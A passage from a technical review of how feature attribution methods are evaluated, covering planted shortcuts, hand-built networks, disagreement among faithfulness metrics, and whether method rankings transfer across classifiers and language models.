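F must include every place where a mark could have appeared. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model may predict "negative" because the top is empty, and an attribution that highlights the empty top would then be correct.

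Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, using watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue as the planted features. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all of the attribution should have been inside the altered regions. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best of the five methods. It placed 69% of its attribution in these regions, which covered 40% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have scored 40%. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark when the evidence was its presence than when it was its absence.

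The researchers also randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A network with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

In a variant where only half of each review's articles matched the label, the informative articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. Every run had over 97% accuracy, so the runs varied much less in their use of the articles than in how much attention they gave them. Part of this mismatch may arise before the attention layer, because a recurrent network mixes each word with its context and may move information about an article such as "the" to neighboring positions. Reading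 the weights as scores for words would still be misleading.

### Planted shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up tokens in ordinary texts and compared BERT with an LSTM. They enlarged each training set by 20% with texts in which these tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one token gives the label.
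- **Token in context:** that token gives the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the order of two tokens gives the label.

The researchers checked that models trained on the enlarged data were almost perfect on new texts with the shortcut, and their accuracy was at least 99.7%. They also checked that models trained on the original data did no better than chance on the same texts, and accuracy there was 50%. An attribution's score is its precision, the share of the planted tokens that it ranks at the top. The table shows results for SST-2. Integrated gradients starts from an unknown-word token for the LSTM and a mask token for BERT.

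| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

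The size of the gradient identifies the planted pairs almost perfectly in BERT but finds only about half of them in the LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the input works much better for the LSTM than for BERT. Even on the LSTM alone, the best method depends on the kind of shortcut.

Comparing models is more meaningful with planted ground truth than with masking scores. Both networks use the shortcut, and the score requires no masked inputs, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.50 can't come from different reactions to a mask token in the test. But the gap depends on the method as well as the model. BERT is easier to explain when judged by the size of the gradient, while the LSTM is easier to explain when judged by gradient × input.

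Bastings and colleagues report one training run per model, so another seed might change some of these numbers. They suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because of its residual connections, which let signals skip layers, but they didn't test this.

The check for the token in context also has a gap. Every test text contained both tokens, so a network that looked only at the one naming the label would be just as accurate. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by adding one of the two tokens to some ordinary training texts without changing their labels. If the LSTM learned to rely on one token anyway, a method with a precision of 0.50 could be describing it accurately. This seems unlikely to fully explain the score, since integrated gradients ranked both tokens highest for most texts on the same LSTM.

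### Networks written by hand

High accuracy doesn't show that a model uses all the planted features, because different models can solve the same task with different information. *AttributionLab* describes a dataset with informative objects planted at both the center and the edge of each image. A trained network reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. Attributions that correctly excluded the center would have scored lower against the planted ground truth.

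The *AttributionLab* researchers therefore set the network's weights themselves. Their main network identifies which of several colors covers the most pixels. For each color, it has a detector for the red, green and blue values, and each detector outputs 1 if the value matches and 0 if it doesn't. The network combines them as follows:

$$C(r,g,b)=\text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so C is 1 only when all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel of a given color counts equally, so the correct attribution follows from the design.

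Integrated gradients passed the researchers' test when its baseline was the true background color, a dark gray (20 in each channel), but failed with the usual black baseline (0 in each channel). Occlusion showed the same pattern. On a trained network, nobody knows the right baseline, so it would be hard to tell whether a bad result came from the method or the baseline. A test on one hand-built network can show that a method, with those settings, doesn't always work on networks of that kind, but it can't show that the method always does.

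The researchers also built a version of the model that behaves erratically on unfamiliar inputs. Its extra channels respond to any color that is not part of the design and send signals to later layers through random connections. The two versions behave identically on ordinary images. The researchers ranked attribution methods by masking scores and by ground truth, then computed the rank correlation.

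| Score | Predictable on unseen colors | Erratic on unseen colors |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Crothers and colleagues could only infer that unfamiliar inputs distort masking scores. Here the networks differ only in their response to such inputs, and all three scores agree less with the planted ground truth when that response is erratic. The correlations are well below 1 even for the predictable network, so unfamiliar inputs aren't the only problem. The size of the effect depends on how erratic the designers made the network, and we don't know how closely its behavior resembles a trained network's.

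### Inputs that cannot matter

It is possible to keep a trained network and still know something for certain about it, by cutting some of its connections. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), the input is a two-by-two grid of photographs. Each photograph goes through the network's convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier at the end, so the prediction for one cannot depend on the other three. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the right photograph:

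$$L_i=\frac{\text{positive attribution in photograph } i}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

Evenly spread attribution scores 0.25, and perfect attribution scores 1. Two opposite corners contain different images of the same class, which exposes methods that highlight anything resembling the class. In one example, Grad-CAM highlights a butterfly in the bottom-right corner that could not have affected the prediction being explained.

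Unlike a gray patch, a cut connection adds nothing to the input that could affect the output. But the test only identifies impossible attributions, so a method could get a perfect score even if it highlighted irrelevant pixels within the right photograph.

Rao and colleagues also noticed that researchers often compare methods that explain different amounts of the network. Integrated gradients usually explains the whole network, from the pixels to the output, while Grad-CAM usually explains only the part after the last convolutional layer. Explaining that part is easier, and later layers also tend to represent whole objects. When Rao and colleagues applied all the methods at the same layers, the differences between some of them almost disappeared.

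The meaning of "the same layer" is less clear for two different networks. Rao and colleagues chose the ninth convolutional layer as the middle of VGG19 and the end of a block of layers as the middle of ResNet-152. Even if both networks are explained from their last convolutional layer, the computation after that layer may be more complicated in one than in the other.

### Preferences for positions and punctuation

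Instead of planting a feature, an experiment can use data that contains no feature to find. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT, with ten seeds each, on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. They then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest. If no position or token type were favored, the top-ranked tokens would be evenly distributed.

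The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the results and an even distribution, averaged over the six methods. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| Sequences made of | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and periods | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Periods and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
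| Punctuation marks, each used once | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT's attributions depended less on position than BERT's in two of the three datasets, but more on token type in all three. Position bias also varied with the attribution method. On the sequences of unique punctuation marks, it was 0.44 with plain gradients and 0.24 with LIME for BERT, and 0.05 and 0.03 for ModernBERT.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not detect the position bias. Both were close to zero for every method, including plain gradients, which had the strongest bias in most cases.

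Kamp and colleagues argue that at least some of the bias comes from the methods, because different methods gave different results on the same trained model. This is plausible but not conclusive. A model trained on random labels still computes some function, which may really respond more to the first token than to the tenth. Two methods that define importance differently can also disagree without either being wrong. And since removing the top token barely changed the output, the rankings may reflect tiny differences that would hardly matter in a model that had learned something.

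The researchers therefore added a natural task, deciding whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Each text had three sentences of the same class, and the dataset included all six orders of each set of three. If the attributions were unbiased, the top-ranked word would appear in each position equally often. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98, and the biases were generally smaller. BERT's attributions still favored the last sentence, especially for texts with no causal statement. Someone comparing BERT with ModernBERT on such texts might take a preference for late words as something BERT had learned about causes.

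### Watermarks that stand out

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tests whether attributions reveal which image classifiers have learned a shortcut. The researchers trained convolutional networks to distinguish 4,800 cat images from 4,800 dog images under three conditions. In the confounded condition, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark. In the balanced condition, half of each class had it, and in the third, no image did. The researchers trained 25 networks per condition, using five splits of the data and five random seeds.

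The networks learned different things. The confounded networks scored 92.3 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks and 79.0 on balanced images, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The balanced networks scored about 89 on both.

Their attributions were much more alike. For all five attribution methods, the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Across the confounded and balanced networks, the presence of a watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variance in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned the shortcut explained only 2% or 3%. Someone comparing the attributions of a confounded and a balanced network would probably miss the main difference between the networks.

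Clark and colleagues conclude that a feature's visual salience matters more than how useful it is for the task. Their results with a reversed color scale, in which dark pixels had high values, support this. The images contained the same information and the retrained networks were about as accurate, but two of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did so in two of the three conditions.

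However, a model may use a feature that is uninformative about the class. A network may need to detect a watermark in order to subtract it from the cat underneath, just as the linear model in the discussion of ROAR used an uninformative feature to cancel noise. Watermarks also affected the outputs of networks that had never seen one, whose accuracy on balanced images fell slightly, from 89.8 to 87.1, when watermarks appeared. An attribution method that gives the watermark some importance may therefore be faithful to all three kinds of network.

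The reversed colors also have a simpler explanation for integrated gradients. If the baseline is zero, as it usually is, reversing the scale changes the baseline from black to white. A bright watermark is then close to the baseline and gets less credit. That would be another case of the baseline problem in *AttributionLab*, although it wouldn't explain why the confounded and balanced networks got such similar attributions.

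A more direct test of faithfulness would use the paired images, which differ only in the watermark. It would measure how much the watermark changes each network's output and check whether the attribution predicts the change. The test would require no masks, and the confounded and balanced networks were both trained on images with and without the watermark.

### From planted features to natural tasks

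Planted features are usually easier to define than the evidence in natural data. A made-up token that always determines the label is a much simpler signal than the tone of a film review. Clark and colleagues warn that conspicuous planted objects, such as artificial lesions in medical scans, may make attribution methods look better than they are. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers most need help with artifacts that are hard to see, and none of the five methods they tested detected these reliably.

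Making the planted task more natural makes the correct answer less certain. If Zhou and colleagues keep 80% of the original labels instead of half, a perfect model must still use the watermark, but it may also use the bird. They apply Shapley values to the model's accuracy with and without each source of information. For a perfect model, the watermark's share is then at least

$$1.5 - r = 0.7$$

The share can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1, depending on how much the model has learned about the birds. Two models could therefore have different attributions that are both correct, and we could no longer use the planted feature to predict which one to expect.

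The studies also cover few kinds of model. Clark and colleagues used one standard convolutional design, *AttributionLab* has no transformers, and Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts with two classes. These studies don't establish whether the methods would rank in the same order across a larger set of models.

Planting features, like training on masks, requires retraining or rebuilding the models, so it can't be used to directly test explanations of models already in use. It can still serve as a preliminary check, and Zhou and colleagues recommend first trying the attribution method on models trained so that they must use a known feature. To compare two architectures, one would plant the same feature in both. If the method finds the feature in one and misses it in the other, as gradient size did with BERT and the LSTM, a similar gap on natural data is no reason to call either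 model less interpretable.

### Would looking at test examples do as well?

Attributions may also not be worth this much effort. They show which features mattered in individual inputs, but a developer could instead collect inputs that produce a certain behavior and look for what they have in common. Neither approach reveals much about inputs very different from those examined. The watermark study gives some support to this doubt about attributions, because the shortcut was far clearer from the confounded networks' lower scores on balanced images than from the attributions.

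A benchmark by Casper and colleagues (2023) is also discouraging. They planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong prediction, in an image classifier and compared the output of 16 attribution methods with the true location of the trigger. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except one almost always had a larger average error than a blank map. This baseline is hard to interpret. When a trigger is small, a blank map is correct nearly everywhere, so a method can help a person find the trigger and still have a larger error. But a map that highlighted only one pixel of the trigger would have had a smaller error than the blank map.

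The best reply is that a test on balanced images works only if someone already suspects the watermark. Zhou and colleagues make this point about medical scans, where nobody can anticipate every artifact. Bastings and colleagues cite sentiment classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The top-ranked words from a few reviews could reveal this, although someone who read the model's errors carefully might notice it too.

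Attributions have also helped people find new failures. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) used token-level scores to help people alter texts until a language classifier failed. This took a lot of human effort, and they searched only for small changes to existing texts.

To compare the two approaches directly, experimenters could plant a shortcut and have two groups of developers look for it. One group would get attributions, and the other would get only test examples and the model's predictions.

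## Does a ranking of methods found on one model hold on others?

Someone choosing an attribution method usually has to rely on tests that other people ran on other models. Suppose method A scores 0.60 on one model and method B scores 0.50, with higher scores being better. The table shows two possible results on another model.

| Method | Model 1 | Model 2, if the ranking holds | Model 2, if the ranking reverses |
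|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Both methods score much lower on model 2 in either case. Statisticians call this difference in level the main effect of the model, and it doesn't matter to someone who already has a model and needs a method. The main effect of the method is A's average lead over B. Whether a recommendation transfers depends on the method-by-model interaction, which is how much that lead changes from one model to the other. If y is the score of method i on model j, then

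$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}$$

where μ is the overall average, α and β are the main effects of the method and the model, and γ is the interaction.

When the ranking holds, A's lead over B shrinks from 0.10 on one model to 0.05 on the other. This interaction is harmless because A scores 20% higher than B on both models. When the ranking reverses, A's lead goes from 0.10 to −0.05, and no rescaling that keeps the order within each model can remove the reversal.

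With two methods and two models, the ranking reverses exactly when the interaction γ is larger in size than the method effect α. In the example, γ is 0.0375, α is 0.0125 and the model effect β is 0.1125. The model therefore accounts for 89% of the variance in the four scores, the interaction for 10% and the method for 1%. An interaction can be small compared with the differences between models and still make the recommendation wrong.

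### Nine methods on three text classifiers

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, trained BERT, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM on three tasks, with five random seeds each. They masked from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, most important first, and computed the area under the performance curve, so lower is better. Gradient methods produce a vector for each word, which they reduced to one score by either averaging its values or taking its length (the L2 norm), which ignores signs.

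Here are some of their results for the sentiment of tweets:

| Method | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 37.04 | 35.86 | 36.75 |
| LIME | 42.17 | 65.78 | 54.95 |
| Occlusion | 52.23 | 61.17 | 48.68 |
| Shapley value sampling | 52.99 | 64.72 | 53.97 |
| Gradient × input, averaged | 55.52 | 64.45 | 48.71 |
| Guided backpropagation, averaged | 57.56 | 44.93 | 43.72 |

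Three other gradient variants scored between 35.6 and 39.3 on all three networks. This leading group's advantage transfers well, since every gradient method with the L2 norm beat both LIME and occlusion in all nine combinations of network and task.

The other five methods rank in the same order on the CNN and the LSTM but in a different order on BERT. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.7. LIME is the best of the five on BERT and the worst on the other two networks, and the reverse is true of averaged guided backpropagation.

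Chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain why the ranking of LIME and occlusion changes between models. LIME beats occlusion by 10.1 points on BERT but loses by 4.6 on the CNN and 6.3 on the LSTM. If we treat the scores as independent, these gaps are 2.5, 4.7 and 3.6 times their standard errors. The ranking also depends on the task, since LIME beats occlusion on all three networks when the texts are film reviews.

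The published averages for tweets are enough to divide the variance for this one task and metric.

| Methods included (calculated) | Due to method | Due to network | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 74.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| The five outside the leading group | 15.8% | 35.5% | 48.7% |

Differences between seeds would account for only 6% or 7% of the interaction in either row. The share due to the method depends heavily on which methods are included. With all nine, it mostly reflects the gap between the leading group and the rest. Among the other five, the average ranking does little to predict which method is best on a particular network.

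The masks might have caused these reversals, because each network responds to them differently. But Bastings and colleagues found a similar reversal between BERT and an LSTM in a test that scored methods using planted tokens instead of masked inputs. So the reversals seem to come partly from how the methods work on different networks.

The main effect of the model is harder to interpret. On film reviews, all nine methods got their best scores on the LSTM. But the LSTM's F1 score on this task was only 0.567, compared with 0.856 for BERT, so its performance curve started much lower. That would make the area under the curve smaller, and the score better, even if the LSTM's explanations were no better.

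Atanasova and colleagues also compared pairs of networks with the same architecture, checking whether larger differences in internal activations came with larger differences in explanations. No method was best for every architecture and task, though occlusion did best on the LSTM for all three tasks.

### Eight methods on image networks

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tested eight methods on six convolutional networks and four image datasets, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. They reported results for 26 of the 48 possible combinations of network, dataset and removal order. For the three networks and three datasets with complete results, they computed Spearman correlations between the rankings of methods. They call a correlation strong if it exceeds 0.8.

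| What differs between the rankings | Pairs compared | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Order of removal | 9 | 0 |

Both strong correlations between networks come from comparing ResNet-18 with Inception-v4 on photographs of food, one for each order of removal. The dataset comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data, because a network trained on different images is also a different model.

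Rankings can still be related when their correlation is weaker. If one of eight methods drops from first to fifth and the rest keep their order, the correlation is 0.76, which falls short of "strong". But some changes were large. Layer-wise relevance propagation was the worst method on Inception-v4 for ImageNet when the most important pixels were masked first, but it did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

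Rankings changed much less during the training of a single network. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the ranking after 200 epochs was almost the same as after 100 or 150. Rankings also agreed closely across Hesse and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNets. Neither result shows what happens when networks start from different random weights.

Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, whose fill hides which pixels are missing, in four of their settings and found no strong correlation between any of the four rankings. Rong and colleagues' own test of ROAD without retraining also showed limited agreement, with a correlation of only 0.58 between the two orders of removal.

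Their answer to the inconsistency is to combine all 26 rankings into one. For each pair of methods, they calculate how often one beats the other, convert this frequency to log-odds, and find a score κ for each method so that

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P(p \text{ beats } q)}{1 - P(p \text{ beats } q)}$$

Gradient × input ranked first with a score of 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07. Deconvolution, another method based on backpropagation, ranked last with −3.97. Converted back to probabilities, these scores give gradient × input only about a 56% chance of beating integrated gradients, but a more than 99% chance of beating deconvolution. The leaderboard is therefore a good reason to avoid deconvolution, but it gives little basis for choosing between the top two methods on a new network.

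Duan and colleagues hope that a wider range of test cases will also cancel out the bias caused by removing pixels. Averaging can cancel biases that point in different directions on different networks, but not a bias that all convolutional networks share. Their benchmark has no vision transformers.

*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) compared seven methods on five datasets and eight types of model, including transformers. Its metric involves no masking. An attribution scores well if it stays the same when a change to the image, such as a shift in brightness, leaves the prediction unchanged, and if it changes when the prediction does. For flips and rotations, the attribution should move with the image. Transformers scored higher on average than convolutional networks for every method. On Hesse and colleagues' single-deletion score, by contrast, most methods did worst on a vision transformer.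 Both studies included ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, so even a consistent difference between architectures may depend on the metric.

### How reliable are the metrics?

A metric may also disagree with itself from one image to the next. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a test from psychology, where researchers check whether different raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

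$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement observed between images and D<sub>e</sub> the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones give about 0. (This α has nothing to do with the α in the two-by-two example.)

One study scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using one convolutional network. The highest alpha was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often require. Without the edge detector it was 0.37, and when random colors replaced the removed pixels it was no higher than 0.30.

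A simple case helps to interpret these numbers. With only two methods, if A beats B on a share p of the images, two randomly chosen images disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and chance disagreement is ½. Therefore

$$\alpha = 1 - 4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2$$

An alpha of 0.48 then means that A wins on about 85% of images, and 0.65 means about 90%. If A wins on 60%, alpha is only 0.04, but a test on 10,000 images would still show clearly that A wins more often. A low alpha is a problem for a doctor who needs the best explanation of one scan. It matters less to someone choosing a method for its average performance, as long as the new images and model resemble those in the test.

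The average rankings also depended on the order in which pixels were replaced. When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient × input or SHAP ranked highest, depending on the replacement color. When the least important were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition (a way of passing relevance back through the network) did best, and gradient × input came last. Tomsett and colleagues explain that the edge detector, which ignores the network, gives low scores to large areas of uniform color, and replacing these with the average color removes little information.

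For SHAP, the AOPC scores from the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high AOPC is good in one order and bad in the other, so if the correlation uses the raw scores, as it seems to, SHAP tended to do well on one test for the same images where it did badly on the other. A likely reason is that some images lose their predicted class easily no matter what is removed.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes that a reliable test isn't necessarily valid. A metric that always ranked methods alphabetically would get an alpha of 1 without measuring how good the methods are.

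Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, asked whether metrics can distinguish better explanations from worse ones. For one positive film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME ranked best of four methods and occlusion worst by the share of words removed before the prediction changed. Their positions were reversed when the methods were ranked by sufficiency.

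To choose between metrics, they define diagnosticity as the probability that a metric F prefers explanation u to explanation v when u really is more faithful:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

The study takes u from an attribution method and v from random scores, because nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful. It tested six metrics on BERT and a convolutional network. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had the highest diagnosticity, and metrics based on a change of class had the lowest. One of these low-scoring metrics, the share of words removed before the class changes, equals one minus the fidelity that Crothers and colleagues used, so its low diagnosticity counts against fidelity too. Inputs whose class never changes may be part of the reason, because u and v then get the same score.

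But a metric could pass this test perfectly and still rank two real methods in the wrong order. The test also assumes that attribution methods beat random scores, and several of them did not under ROAR.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) found an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for normalized comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalized sufficiency. A coin toss would score 0.5, so ties probably count against the metrics. Versions that account for the size of the attributions scored 0.529 and 0.462. Diagnosticity varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, so a metric that works well on one dataset may work badly on another.

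Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, extended Tomsett and colleagues' analysis to 14 metrics and eight datasets. They also found that different metrics seem to measure different properties, and that results on one dataset may not hold on another. Their classification of metrics helps explain why the metrics disagree. Removing the most important pixels tests the top of a ranking, removing the least important tests the bottom, and sensitivity-n tests all of it. A method can identify the key pixels and still order the unimportant ones badly, so disagreement between these metrics isn't always a sign of error.

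One recommendation is to test attribution methods again for each use. This avoids relying on a ranking from another model, but someone still has to choose a metric.

### Baselines and preprocessing

Part of what looks like an effect of the model may come from how people prepared the data. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because some produce worse explanations. They train a network on data generated by

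$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

where ε is noise and the four features have means of 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose the network learns the formula exactly, and take the input (0.8, 2, 1.5, 1).

| Attribution (calculated) | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.8 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of means | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |

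Both rankings of X₂ are correct. Its value adds 2 to the prediction compared with a baseline of zero, which ranks it second, and adds nothing compared with an average case, which ranks it last.

Preprocessing can change the baseline without anyone noticing. Many people standardize their data by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then stands for the mean, so integrated gradients with the usual baseline of zeros gives the last row of the table instead of the middle one. Standardizing also multiplies each plain gradient by the feature's standard deviation, so the gradient for X₄, a yes/no feature, falls from 1 to 0.49.

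The choice of numbers used to encode categories has a similar effect. If "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1, a baseline of zero means "no". If they are −1 and 1, zero is halfway between them, and a "yes" gets half as much credit. Two teams could train equivalent models on the same data and get different feature rankings, and someone comparing methods might then mistake a difference in preprocessing for a difference between models.

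### Three criteria and three winners

Even when the model, input and baseline are fixed, a different explanation can score best on each of three common criteria. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this with a model of four features that outputs 20 when all are present. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the selected features are the two with the highest attributions.

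| Attribution of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity here is the attributions' average squared error in predicting the effect of removing single features, so the first explanation is perfect. But if only its top two features remain, the output is 1. Those two features matter a great deal when the others are present but hardly at all when the others are missing. The output never rises when a feature is removed, so the example doesn't depend on an erratic model.

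The paper divides each criterion into three choices:

- **Comparison:** which altered inputs the model receives.
- **Assessment:** what response from the model counts in the explanation's favor.
- **Aggregation:** how the results for different inputs become one score.

Comprehensiveness and AOPC both measure the drop in the model's output, but they compare different inputs. Infidelity measures how accurately the attributions predict each change in the output. Faithfulness correlation combines its results with a correlation, while the others take an average.

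The paper argues that requiring faithfulness doesn't settle these choices, because an attribution has no fixed meaning. These disagreements are therefore not measurement errors that better metrics will eliminate. The paper's remedy is to decide what the explanation is for and justify the three choices on that basis. If this is right, Duan and colleagues mix the answers to two questions when they combine rankings from both orders of removal.

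The argument is convincing for disagreements between criteria, but it explains only some of the instability described above. Even under a single criterion, Tomsett and colleagues found that rankings varied between images, and Atanasova and colleagues found that they reversed between networks. The analysis also assumes a fixed model, so it doesn't show whether a result will transfer to another. And a constructed example shows that criteria can disagree, but not how often they do.

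### Dividing the variance

None of these studies measures how much of the variance comes from each of the data, model, method and metric. Tomsett and colleagues used one model, and say that the model, method and metric are too closely linked to separate the sources of variance. Atanasova and colleagues varied the task, network, method and seed, but used only one masking score. Duan and colleagues come closest, testing every combination of three networks, three datasets and two removal orders, but they report correlations between pairs of rankings and did not repeat any training runs.

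A suitable experiment would test every method with every metric on every combination of dataset and architecture, using the same inputs and preprocessing. It would also train each combination several times from different random weights. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether LIME does badly on an architecture or only on one trained copy of it. Three datasets and four architectures, with five training runs for each combination, would give 60 trained models. Testing eight methods on them with three metrics and two removal operators would produce 2,880 average scores.

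Metrics have different units, so the experimenters should analyze each one separately or convert its scores to a common scale. To compare methods, they could use A's lead over B on each model, which removes the model's main effect. If the lead averages δ across architectures, has a standard deviation of τ and follows a normal distribution, the chance that A also beats B on a new architecture is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi(\delta/\tau)$$

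where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An average lead of 0.05 gives an 84% chance if τ is 0.05, and 69% if τ is 0.10. Four architectures would give only a rough estimate of τ, and testing more images on the same four wouldn't improve it much.

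## What changes for language models that generate text?

Most of the models so far were classifiers, which read an input and output one score per class. Models such as Llama and GPT-4o predict the next token, add it to the text and repeat. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token, or a sum in logarithms:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

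The probability of each token depends on the response so far as well as on the prompt. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris. Paris lies on the Seine." Masking "France" should make the first "Paris" much less likely, but it may hardly affect the second, because the model can still copy the first. A score averaged over the whole response can therefore drop less for a model that repeats itself.

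Masking is also harder because models such as GPT-2 have no mask token. Removing part of a prompt may change the task, for example by leaving a passage with no question to answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model may also answer from what it learned in training, without using the passage. Masking the passage then doesn't change the answer, however good or bad the attribution is.

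### Choices to make before comparing two models

An evaluator has to decide which output to score. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) computes attributions for each of eight models' own responses to seven prompts. If two models respond differently, their attributions explain different text. Scoring both on the same response avoids this, but one of them might never have generated that response. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead generates new text from the altered prompt and uses another model to judge whether it implies the original sentence. This allows for changes in wording but adds the second model's errors. Restricting the answer to a label is simpler, and most of the comparisons below do that.

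Different models split the same text into different tokens, so the evaluator should mask whole words or sentences. The evaluator must also decide which parts of the prompt to leave unmasked. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, excludes the chat template's formatting tokens and keeps the generated tokens fixed.

Removal operators vary just as much. *Tracing the Evidence* uses a padding token for words and blurring for images, while *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts an attribution as faithful only if the model's training covered the kind of altered input used to define that attribution. Most existing models would fail this test. The evaluator also has to fix how much of the prompt remains, since a score may otherwise reflect the amount removed.

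### Three architectures without masks

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) compared architectures without removing any words from the input. They trained an LSTM, a QRNN (a faster relative of the LSTM) and a transformer on the same Wikipedia text. To avoid explaining a choice among thousands of words, they replaced each network's last layer with one that predicts only a grammatical property of the next word, such as whether it is singular or plural.

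Ding and Koehn tested the plausibility of attributions on phrases such as "the consultant that loves the parents", which needs a singular verb next. If the network predicts "singular", the attribution passes when "consultant" scores higher than "parents". If the network wrongly predicts "plural", "parents" should score higher. To test faithfulness, they measured whether the scores stayed similar after they swapped nouns for others of the same kind ("nun" for "woman"), and after they replaced the network with a smaller one they had trained to imitate it.

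The table shows results for number agreement in natural sentences. The last two columns give the correlation with the smaller network's attributions when the prediction was correct.

| Network | Pass rate, SmoothGrad | Pass rate, integrated gradients | Correlation, SmoothGrad | Correlation, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.780 | 0.816 | 0.242 | 0.548 |
| QRNN | 0.575 | 0.697 | 0.043 | 0.259 |
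| Transformer | 0.842 | 0.734 | 0.584 | 0.239 |

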